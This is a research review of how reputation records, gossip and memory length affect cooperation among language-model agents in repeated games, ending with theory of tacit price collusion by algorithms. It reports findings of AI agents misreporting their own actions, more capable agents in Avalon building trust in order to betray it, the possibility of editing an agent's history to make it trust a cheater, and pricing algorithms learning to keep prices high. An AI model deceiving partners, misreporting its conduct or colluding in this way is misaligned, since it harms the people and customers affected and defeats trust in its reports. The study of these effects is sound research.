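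Mehmet Ekmekci replied in 2011 that the problem comes from letting buyers see everything. In his model, a central body observes all the results but publishes only a current rating from a limited set. Buyers never learn enough to be certain about the seller, so the seller always has a rating to protect. Ekmekci showed that, under a suitable rating system, the seller's expected payoff stays close to what it could get by committing to honesty, however long the market has run. The result still requires buyers to think that some sellers are honest by nature. He also constructed other limited systems that make almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off, so a complete, permanent record may not be the best basis for a reputation for either side.

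### A comparison in which reputation did poorly

Tewolde and colleagues ran the broadest test of these ideas on language-model agents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each model's instructions were to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the one used here.
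- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.
- In the public goods game, three players choose whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller who named it gets 2 points extra and the other loses 2.

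In one condition the agents played each game once, and in another they played repeatedly with the same partners. In two reputation conditions, they met random partners each round and saw a record of each partner's past play. The simpler record showed the partner's last three rounds. The higher-order record added the histories of the opponents from those rounds, and of those opponents' own opponents. In all the repeated conditions, the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round. The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

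| | Played once | Same partners | New partners, simple record | New partners, higher-order record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Records of strangers' conduct helped, but much less than having a fixed partner did. They also helped less than two arrangements that need no memory. Letting the agents delegate their moves to a mediator brought the average to 0.70, and letting them sign contracts with payments attached brought it to 0.80.

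The result for higher-order records is only weak evidence against the theory that players need such information to recognise a justified refusal. Almost two thirds of the gap between the two kinds of record comes from the trust game, and in the prisoner's dilemma the difference is within the margin of error. Higher-order records also had little chance to help in this experiment. Tewolde and colleagues explain that a player using the standing rule needs the complete history to calculate everyone's label, and these records went back only three rounds. The simple record already showed both sides' moves, which may be all that players need, according to Clark and colleagues.

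In the prisoner's dilemma, average payoffs were somewhat higher when records covered two rounds rather than three or four. With simple records, the average was 1.49 points for two rounds, 1.41 for three and 1.42 for four. With higher-order records, it was 1.54, 1.36 and 1.41. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly. That may be right, but the evidence comes from one game and a narrow range of record lengths, and payoffs were no lower with four rounds than with three. With a fixed partner, the length of the record made little difference.

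Reputation also tended to work better when another round was less likely, even though players then have less reason to protect their reputations. The scoring may explain part of this. Tewolde and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds and gave later rounds less weight when the chance of continuing was lower. If cooperation declined during a game, the same behaviour would have scored higher when that chance was lower.

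The agents' reactions to the records suggest that it did decline. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, as indirect reciprocity requires. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. An agent therefore gained little by helping a stranger. A second model classified the agents' written reasoning and found uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of the reputation decisions and essentially no appeals to reciprocity.

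### Gossip between agents that never meet again

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) got far better results from public gossip. Nine agents running on the same model played 36 rounds of the donation game, with one pair playing in each round and no pair meeting twice. The donor could give up 1 point to give the recipient 5. The recipient then posted a message about the donor for every agent to read, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers compared this with games in which nobody could post.

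Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, and the highest helping rate was 36%, from GPT-4o Mini. With gossip, helping rates were 60% to 100%. In a second game, where both players in each pair chose at the same time, gossip still raised cooperation for every model, but the rates varied much more, from 17% to 100%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the agents were protecting their reputations or simply being nice. They proved that selfish players can sustain cooperation in this game if δ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here, and that they cannot do so if everyone knows when the game will end. The models' rates of helping, all with gossip, varied accordingly:

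| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 | Known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |

The first two models helped when it served their long-term interest and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o Mini helped regardless, so its behaviour is not evidence that reputation works. The prompts included an explanation of how to find an equilibrium, which might have shown the models what to do. When Zhu and colleagues removed the explanation, DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini still helped every time, but Kimi-K2's rate of helping fell from 73% to 46%.

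To test false gossip, the researchers added two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than those two, partly because they checked the gossip against their own experience. Letting donors report on themselves did more harm than false gossip. Qwen3-235B, which had helped 69% of the time, stopped helping altogether and reported its own actions truthfully only 36% of the time.

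In another variation, recipients could post only a 1 or a 0. o4-mini's rate of helping fell to 20% when the prompt did not explain the digits, but was 99% when the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning. For this model, an explained score worked as well as a written message. Other models did better with written messages. Kimi-K2, for example, helped 73% of the time with full messages and 56% with the explained digits. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be relying on ideas about praise and blame learned from human writing.

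### Agents that choose their partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepuNet, a system in which agents can also avoid those they distrust. Each of 20 GPT-4o mini agents wrote a short assessment of every agent it met, with a score from −1 to 1, and updated it after new encounters or gossip. It then decided whether to stay connected to that agent. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and made investments that a partner could embezzle. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds.

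| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These effects are large, but they are only weak evidence about strangers. The agents did nearly as well without gossip, when they relied on their own experience of each other. Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off defectors, so they kept dealing with partners they already knew. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from direct reciprocity and the freedom to leave. Ren and colleagues did not test reputations without partner choice, which would have separated the two effects.

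### Passing strategies to the next generation

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025) examines what happens when successful agents pass on their strategies. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds of a donor game, in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave. The donor could see how much the recipient last gave and to whom, what the agent it gave to had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The richer half of the agents then survived, and six new ones joined after reading the survivors' strategies. The process ran for ten generations.

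The outcome depended heavily on the model, even though all three had the same kind of record available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations. Their results varied widely between runs, but in some runs their average final holdings reached thousands of units. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no clear trend and held hundreds of units at most. GPT-4o agents became less generous in every run and ended with a few dozen units at most. The Claude agents gave more from the start, and the more generous among them were more likely to survive, which suggests that they directed their gifts towards others who gave.

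The rules also discouraged cooperation. Agents read in their prompt, which is given in the longer 2024 version of the paper, that only the best-performing half would survive, so every gift strengthened a competitor. Zhu and colleagues add that the game had a fixed length, so purely selfish players would not have cooperated at all. The Claude agents' success is therefore hard to explain by self-interest, and is better evidence of the model's dispositions than of the record's effect.

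### Reputation in a game of deception

Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, studied reputation in Avalon, a party game with secret teams. Most players are good and try to complete missions, while an evil minority tries to sabotage them without being caught. In the main experiment, five GPT-5.1 agents played 50 games together. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes on each other, which they read before the next game. The study shows how agents use reputations, although these agents were not strangers.

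The agents referred to past games 105 times in their discussions. Ellawela counted the favourable words in the notes from the first 20 games and compared the two agents with the most against the two with the fewest. In the remaining games, the pair with the most got 46% more places on mission teams, or 38% more excluding the times agents picked themselves.

Agents may not have deserved this extra trust. The software assigned roles at random before each game, so an agent's honesty in earlier games did not indicate which side it was on now. The notes also partly reflected the luck of the draw, because agents were far more likely to call a player "straightforward" after games in which that player had been on the good side. In game 35, one agent warned that relying on past games "can be a trap". An agent's record can also mislead after its owner changes the model behind it.

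Memory may still have helped the honest side. The evil team won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 matching games without it, though the difference could be due to chance. Ellawela also found that evil agents with more time to reason were more likely to behave well in early missions and betray the team later. They did so in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 low-effort games in the other experiments. More capable agents may therefore be better at building trust to exploit it.

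### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different standards of comparison. In *CoopEval*, simple records raised the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.32. This improvement looks weak because Tewolde and colleagues compared simple records with fixed partners. Zhu and colleagues compared gossip with no information, and Ellawela measured invitations to a team rather than cooperation.

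Helping also gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up in the gossip experiment, but only twice as much in the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma, so reputation could be much less accurate in the gossip experiment and still support cooperation. Zhu and colleagues' agents could expect a longer game, about 100 rounds compared with five in *CoopEval*, but this matters less than it might seem, because o4-mini still helped 97% of the time when δ was 0.5, which implies only two rounds. Reputation is also hard to use against defectors in two of the *CoopEval* games. A player in the public goods game cannot punish one partner without hurting the other, and in the traveller's dilemma most of the models undercut their partners in the first round, before there was any record to read.

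The form of the record probably matters too. Agents in the gossip experiment read a judgement of the donor's conduct, whereas agents in *CoopEval* read a list of moves, or a nested list of other agents' moves, and had to work out what it implied. Tewolde and colleagues accept that their presentation of higher-order records may partly explain why those records did badly.

The most important difference may be the mix of agents. The gossip, RepuNet, donor-game and Avalon experiments each filled a game with copies of one model, while the reputation games in *CoopEval* mixed all six of its models. Copies of a model are likely to read a record the same way, which gives them the common standard that the leading eight require. Different models may draw different conclusions from the same refusal. In the experiment with unexplained digits, o4-mini almost stopped helping when it could not assume that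 others would interpret a signal as it did, which suggests that such differences can matter a lot. Agents with different owners will often run on different models, so the *CoopEval* result is probably the better guide for them, at least until they share a convention for reading each other's records.

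## The case that longer memory makes language-model agents cooperate less

Liu and colleagues use the term "memory curse" for their finding that many language-model agents cooperate less when they can see more of the past. In theory, extra memory should never make cooperation harder. An agent that can see 80 past rounds can ignore 79 of them, and seeing one round is enough to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But language-model agents may not be good at ignoring what is in their prompts.

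### Seven models, four games and up to 80 rounds of history

Liu and colleagues tested seven downloadable models, ranging from Mistral-7B to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. (The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.) The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game, the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs were 100 times those used here. Two or three copies of one model played each game for up to 500 rounds. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that there was a 99% chance of another round, and asked them to maximise their long-run payoff and reason briefly in writing before each move. Each agent saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and the researchers ran every combination three times.

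Cooperation fell with longer recall in 18 of the 28 pairings of seven models with four games. Liu and colleagues class the other ten as "immune" because cooperation stayed at 95% or more. The table shows cooperation rates for six of the pairings.

| | No recall | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 93% | 58% | 7% |
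| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 26% | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15% | 38% | 39% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In all 28 pairings, agents cooperated more with two rounds of recall than with none. The decline came with longer recall, often soon after two rounds. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma had already fallen to 36% with five rounds of recall, so the decline is not limited to very long prompts.

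Each setting was run only three times, but most of the declines are too large to be chance. When recall increased from 2 to 80 rounds, cooperation fell by more than 20 points in 15 of the 18 pairings, and the other three all involved Mistral-7B. Individual figures are less reliable. In the traveller's dilemma with 40 rounds of recall, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% cooperation, with a standard deviation of 47 points, which means its agents cooperated most of the time in one run and hardly ever in the other two. Liu and colleagues think that chance events early on make otherwise identical games develop differently.

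The effect of longer memory depended as much on the game as on the model. Cooperation declined for six of the seven models in the trust game but for only two in the prisoner's dilemma. Some of the steepest declines were in a large model, GPT-OSS-120B.

"Immune" may also be too strong a word. In the prisoner's dilemma, the five immune models almost never defected once they could see even one past round, so a longer history showed them few if any defections. They might have cooperated less if a partner had defected. The classification is also a little generous. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B counts as immune in the trust game although its cooperation dipped to 90% at ten rounds, and Llama-4-Scout counts as immune in the traveller's dilemma although it cooperated only 0.4% of the time with one round of recall.

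### Bad history or long prompts

A longer history makes a longer prompt, and the length itself might confuse a model. To separate the effect of length from the effect of content, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt for the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players cooperated.

| | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
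| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 97% | 51% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 88% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 84% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 45% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 36% | 29% |

This is good evidence that length alone does not cause the decline, because the prompts in the first two columns cover the same number of rounds. All five models cooperated more with the invented history than with two real rounds alone, so a long record can increase cooperation if it is a good one. The benefit shrank as the researchers put real rounds back. With 40 real rounds, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-4-Scout cooperated only 11% to 12% of the time.

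A sensible player would cooperate with a partner that seems to have cooperated 78 times, so the experiment does not show that the agents reason badly about their history. But because the agents rely on that history, anyone who can edit an agent's record could make the agent trust a partner that had cheated it.

In a variation on the traveller's dilemma, the invented history included defections. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3% of the time, compared with 42% when the invented history was all cooperative. Mistral-7B cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 52%. Two Llama models cooperated nearly always in both cases. The invented rounds followed the mix of moves in real play. If that means each model's own play, the Llama models saw hardly any defections, so their results don't show whether they would resist a bad history.

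Liu and colleagues also paired agents that remembered two rounds with agents that remembered 80. In the trust game, the short-memory agent cooperated more often for all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout, the short-memory agent cooperated 32% of the time and the long-memory agent 4%. Both agents played the same game, so the difference seems to come from how much of it they could see. Part of the gap could also come from their roles, because the trust game gives its two players different payoffs and the short-memory agent was always player 1.

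The public goods game is a cleaner test because everyone has the same payoffs. In GPT-OSS-20B groups with one short-memory agent and two long-memory agents, the short-memory agent cooperated 38% of the time and the long-memory agents 5%. The gap was 22 points for Mistral-7B, 5 for Gemma-3-12B and close to zero for the two Llama models. Liu and colleagues also argue that long-memory agents spread distrust to the rest of the group, but this did not happen with every model. Llama-4-Scout groups cooperated 83% of the time when all three agents had short memories, 90% when two had long memories, and 46% when all three did.

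### The part played by reasoning

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to a change in how agents reason. In 378,000 pieces of the agents' written reasoning, they counted forward-looking words such as "future", "signal" and "forgive", and cautious or backward-looking words such as "risk", "betray" and "pattern". When agents could recall 80 rounds, forward-looking words made up 50% of the counted words in pairings immune to the decline and 34% in the rest. In a separate count, words about cooperation became rarer as recall grew, while defensive words hardly changed. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperative words fell from 36 to 15 per thousand, and its defensive words from 14 to 13. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents lose their intention to cooperate rather than become more paranoid.

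These counts cannot establish causation, because an agent that has stopped cooperating has less cooperation to write about. Some of the listed words can also describe any long history, good or bad. For example, one Llama-4-Scout agent twice used "consistently", which counts as backward-looking, while explaining why it would keep cooperating.

A stronger test is to change the reasoning and see whether behaviour changes too. Liu and colleagues took reasoning that six models had written in the public goods game and had another model score how forward-looking it was. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, or trained it further, on 1,751 of the highest-scoring examples. After this training, its cooperation with 80 rounds of recall rose from 50% to 100% in the public goods game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma.

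The researchers selected examples for their reasoning, whatever the final move, but 98% of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral-7B may simply have learned to cooperate. Its success in the other games is not conclusive either. The paper's appendix labels the cooperative move A0 in three of the games, including the training game, so a model that had learned to answer "A0" would do well in all three. (The main text says that the prisoner's dilemma used different labels.) The traveller's dilemma is better evidence, because there A0 is the least cooperative move and the model had to choose A3. It usually did, although at some recall lengths one or two of the eight runs collapsed into undercutting. The fine-tuned agents played copies of themselves, so it is also unclear whether they would still punish a partner that cheats, and an agent that never punishes is easy to exploit.

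Liu and colleagues also told agents to give their moves without written reasoning. In the trust game with 80 rounds of recall, Llama-3.3-70B then cooperated every time, compared with 7% when it reasoned. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate in the traveller's dilemma rose from 35% to 100%. They conclude that reasoning worsens the effect of long memory, perhaps because listing past defections makes retaliation easier to justify.

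That conclusion rests on the game with the largest effect for each model, and the full results are more mixed. Without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 97% at two rounds to 25% at 80, and GPT-OSS-120B's in the trust game fell from 91% to 2%. OpenAI trained both models to reason before answering, though, so the instruction not to may not have stopped them. In the public goods game at 80 rounds, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

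Removing the reasoning seems to have made some models less responsive to history, which is different from making them more cooperative. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma even with no recall, although defecting is then the best reply to whatever its partner does. Gemma-3-12B's results without reasoning are anomalous. It contributed to the public good 79% of the time with three rounds of recall and never at any other length. With reasoning, its rate at three rounds was 71%, so some of these runs may have used the wrong prompt.

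### Agents that can move away

Agents in these games cannot leave a bad partner, but they could in the experiment that Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) describe in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*. They placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on a simulated surface for 500 steps. At each step, every agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate, then played a prisoner's dilemma with all its neighbours. Agents remembered up to three past meetings with each neighbour. In some runs, each agent also had a personality, defined by scores for five traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism.

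| Past meetings remembered | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

When the agents had personalities but no memory, they gathered into large cooperative clusters. When they remembered one meeting, clusters repeatedly formed and collapsed, and when they remembered three, they scattered and mostly defected. The average number of neighbours fell from 17.6 to 2.5. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that distrust starts with less agreeable or more neurotic agents and that memory then helps it spread. Without personalities, cooperation declined more slowly.

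"No memory" meant something different here than in the study by Liu and colleagues. Agents could always see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, which is similar to remembering its last move. This probably explains why agents with no memory cooperated most in this experiment but least in the other. Together, the two studies suggest that agents cooperate more when they know what a partner is doing now, but often cooperate less as they learn more about its past.

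Hishiki and colleagues also measured the emotional tone of sentences in which agents referred to the past, on a scale from −1 to 1. It fell from 0.60 with no memory to −0.24 when agents remembered three meetings. The tone had already become more negative in the first 30 steps, which the researchers take as a sign that the model itself interprets memories negatively. But about half the agents began by defecting, so even early memories included many real defections.

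This evidence comes from a single model. An earlier version of the paper also covered Google's small Gemma 3 model, but the researchers have left out those results pending further validation. The cooperative tendency they attribute to Gemini 2.0 Flash may also depend on the setting, since Affonso found that the same model cooperated at most 18.5% of the time in any round of ordinary ten-round games.

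### People with limited memories

People show a milder version of this pattern. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 368 students played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one used here. To control what players remembered, the experiment put them in anonymous groups of eight and changed partners at random every round. Each player's screen showed only what the player and their current partner had done in their last L meetings, with L between 0 and 4.

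Without any record, cooperation fell to about 10%. It was highest, at about 60%, when players saw two past meetings, and significantly lower when they saw four. Ma and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. Players with longer records were less likely to break a run of mutual cooperation, but a bad memory also influenced players more than a good one. In their model, a player who responds to a partner's record cooperates with probability

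(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L),

where n is the number of remembered meetings in which the partner cooperated, α is about 0.10 and σ about 0.30. If the partner always cooperated, the probability rises from 70% at L = 1 to 99% at L = 4. If the partner defected half the time, it falls from 80% at L = 2 to 76% at L = 4. The model fits the data well, but this is weak support because the researchers chose α and σ to match the cooperation rates that the model explains.

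Liu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that very long memory damages cooperation between people. But the experiment showed players at most four meetings, and even those who saw four ended up cooperating more than half the time. In simulations with programmed players, Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel found in 2012 that limited memory can help cooperation evolve, while Stewart and Plotkin found in 2016 that long memories promote it in small groups.

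### Forgetting as forgiveness

Ma and colleagues found that 70% to 80% of their players roughly followed the rule of cooperating if the partner had cooperated in at least half of the remembered meetings. Under this rule, forgetting past defections can have the same effect as forgiving them. Suppose A and B have defected for a long time, B follows the rule, and A wants to start cooperating again. A has to cooperate alone once before B responds if B remembers two rounds, but 40 times if B remembers 80.

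Each round of cooperating alone costs A 1 point, and each later round of mutual cooperation gains it 1 point. If A has to cooperate alone k times, the cost is 1 + δ + … + δ^(k−1), or (1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ), and the later gain is worth δ^k/(1 − δ). Trying is worthwhile if

δ^k ≥ 1/2.

The minimum δ is 0.5 when k = 1 and 0.983 when k = 40. At the 99% chance of continuing that Liu and colleagues used, A would still gain in both cases if it were sure that B would respond. If A is unsure, it has to believe there is at least a 1% chance that B will respond when k = 1, but at least a 49% chance when k = 40. Long memory can therefore make reconciliation too risky even for a patient agent.

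The reasoning that Liu and colleagues quote fits this account. In the trust game, a Gemma-3-12B agent with two rounds of recall decided to cooperate after a defection to try to break the pattern. Another agent on the same model, with 80 rounds of recall, kept defecting after seeing its partner defect repeatedly. Still, a short memory alone does not make an agent forgiving, as the one-round version of grim trigger shows.

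Forgetting is also the wrong response to some partners. In the experiment by Monoli and colleagues, where the partner always defected, cooperation still fell when the agents' histories were cut to the last three or seven rounds, by 4.4 and 7.0 points respectively, compared with 5.4 points when the histories stayed intact. New defections kept filling the shorter history, and the agents had nothing to gain by forgiving them. With shortened histories, cooperation fell by 8.3 points among agents that wrote reflections on the game and by 2.7 points among the others. The researchers think that the reflections preserved the agents' hostility after the older rounds were removed. But the gap was almost as large when the history stayed intact, so the reflections may have reduced cooperation whether or not the agents forgot earlier rounds.

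Developers are already building systems that forget selectively, such as the one described in *Selective Forgetting* (2026), which deletes obsolete or low-value memories. *FSFM* (2026) argues that such deletion improves efficiency, quality and security. Whether it would also help agents cooperate depends on which memories the system deletes. Deleting the memory of an old accident could help a relationship recover, but a partner that expects its defections to be forgotten has less reason to cooperate. Liu and colleagues suggest future research on selective forgetting and summaries, but nobody seems to have tested yet whether either restores cooperation.

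### Why the folk theorem still holds

These experiments don't contradict the folk theorem, which establishes only that cooperation is possible between patient players. The agents in the study by Liu and colleagues had a 99% chance of another round, which puts δ far above the 0.5 that grim trigger needs. Cooperative equilibria that rely on one remembered round remain equilibria when both players can see 80 rounds.

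The theorem also assumes that players respond to each other as well as possible, which language models may not do. Even players that do can end up defecting permanently. The memory curse is a finding about how particular models behave when several outcomes are possible. It counts against the more optimistic idea that longer records will make agents cooperate more in practice. In the trust game, for example, Gemma-3-12B agents earned 8.6 points a round with two rounds of recall and 5.2 with 80, although mutual cooperation would have earned them 10 in both cases.

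### Newer models and different prompts

All the models Liu and colleagues tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and each played only copies of itself. No published study seems to have tested the current leading models across a wide range of recall lengths. *CoopEval* used newer models but tried only a few lengths.

Newer models respond strongly to what a partner does. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Reciprocity requires this responsiveness, but the same responsiveness could keep such agents retaliating after an accidental defection. Some evidence also suggests that lasting relationships encourage cooperation less in models than in people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large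 Language Models* (2026), five open models, taken together, cooperated slightly less with a fixed partner than with changing ones, while people cooperated more.

The format of a history may matter less than its content. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed agents the same history of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma as a table or as prose, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference in cooperation was 14 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the only statistically significant difference was 6 points, for GPT-5.2. The statistics were added to the full history, so the results do not show what happens when a summary replaces it.

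The wording of an agent's instructions had a much larger effect. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time when the prompt described their goals in prose, but 23% when it listed nearly the same goals as bullet points. Liu and colleagues used the same basic prompt throughout, so their comparison between recall lengths is fair. But a different prompt could change the size of the decline, and perhaps which models show it.

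## The case that memory sustains tacit collusion

The folk theorem also applies to competing sellers, for whom cooperation means high prices. The main evidence that software can learn to keep prices high without an agreement comes from Q-learning agents, which are much simpler than language models.

### How patient the sellers have to be

Suppose n sellers offer identical products at the same cost, in a market where a monopolist would earn a profit of π per period. If they all charge the monopoly price and share the customers equally, each earns π/n. A seller that undercuts the others very slightly gets every customer and almost the whole of π. Under grim trigger, the others then price at cost for ever, and nobody earns anything. Keeping the price high is at least as good as cheating if

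(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive this condition and explain that each extra seller makes collusion harder, because a seller that cheats can take customers from more rivals and gives up a smaller share of future profits.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, one period of recall is enough to carry out the threat.

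The condition assumes that rivals notice a price cut after one period. If they take L periods to notice, the cheat earns π in each of them, which is worth π(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)), or π(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). The condition becomes 1/n ≥ 1 − δ^L, or

δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The table shows the lowest δ at which sellers can sustain the monopoly price.

| | Rivals notice after 1 period | Rivals notice after 2 periods |
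|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Five sellers | 0.80 | 0.89 |

A cheat gets the same head start if rivals notice at once but cannot change their own prices for L periods. Large, infrequent orders give each bidder more to gain by undercutting and delay any retaliation. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk for this reason.

Pricing software has the opposite effect. If sellers update their prices daily and discount future profits at 5% a year, δ is about 0.9999, which is high enough under this formula for more than 7,000 sellers to collude. Nobody expects that many to do so, so impatience is probably not what usually prevents tacit collusion. Sellers also have to detect cheating and settle on the same high price.

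### Telling a cheat from bad luck

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that detection is the central problem for colluding firms. Each firm can gain by secretly undercutting the agreed price, but only until the others find out and match the cut. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one secret discount, its chance of hearing about at least one is 63% when the cheating firm offers discounts to 100 customers, and nearly 100% when it offers them to 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cheating firms to offer discounts to a few large buyers.

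Firms that cannot see a rival's discounts must infer them from the customers they lose, but some customers leave for other reasons. Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could take before its rivals became suspicious. With ten sellers, 100 buyers and a 90% chance that a buyer stays with its usual seller, a cheat could take enough business from each rival to raise its own sales by about 5%, or by about half in total. If the nine rivals pooled their records, it could raise its sales by only about 29% before they noticed.

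A longer record also helps separate cheating from chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) illustrates this with a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50. Losing 20 or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so it is weak evidence of cheating. Losing 400 out of 1,000 is the same rate but would almost never happen with a fair die. Stigler thought that firms would gain little from comparing sales over several periods unless their customers bought frequently, as they do in many online markets.

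In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed how firms might collude when they cannot be sure whether a rival has cheated. In their model, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which can fall because a rival produced more or because demand was weak. Ivaldi and colleagues work through a simpler version by Jean Tirole, with two sellers who see only their own prices and sales. In each period, demand disappears with probability μ, leaving both sellers with no sales. A seller with no sales cannot tell whether demand disappeared or its rival undercut it.

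If the sellers always ignored a period without sales, each could cheat and blame the market. They therefore start a price war whenever either of them sells nothing, price at cost for T periods and then return to the monopoly price. Let V be the expected value of following this plan, starting from a period of high prices. Cheating brings an extra π/2 when there is demand, but makes the seller wait T more periods to get V. Collusion holds if

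δ(1 − δ^T)V ≥ π/2, where V = (1 − μ)(π/2) / [1 − (1 − μ)δ − μδ^(T+1)].

With δ = 0.9, a price war has to last at least two periods to deter cheating if μ is 10%, four if it is 30% and eight if it is 40%. If μ is above about 44%, no price war is long enough. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, but price wars still break out whenever demand disappears. At μ = 10%, they cost the sellers about 15% of the profits they could earn if they could see each other's prices.

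The sellers also have to remember when a price war began so that they can end it together. If they charge the same low price throughout, they need to remember about eight periods to end an eight-period war together. Sellers who can observe less about each other may therefore need longer memories to collude.

Many online sellers don't have this problem, because their rivals' prices are public. Calvano and colleagues point out that Amazon lets sellers retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. Their experiment assumes that every seller can see every price.

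### Two algorithms that learned to punish

Calvano and colleagues tested whether pricing algorithms would learn to collude without instructions to do so, communication or prior knowledge of the market. Their main experiment had two Q-learning sellers, each with 15 possible prices, one period of recall and a discount factor (δ) of 0.95. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and how quickly experimentation declined. A session ended once neither seller had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods, which happened in nearly all sessions.

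The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the combinations. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's. The researchers looked more closely at one combination, which had an average profit gain of 85%. In 64% of its sessions, each seller settled on a constant price, though the two prices often differed. In the rest, the sellers cycled through two or more prices.

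High prices alone would not show collusion, because a badly trained algorithm might not have learned that a lower price would earn more. But in about half of the sessions, each seller's strategy was a best reply to the other's. Across all sessions, the sellers missed out on only about 0.2% of their possible profits on average by not playing a best reply. They rarely reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because they had not learned the best reply to every situation that might arise.

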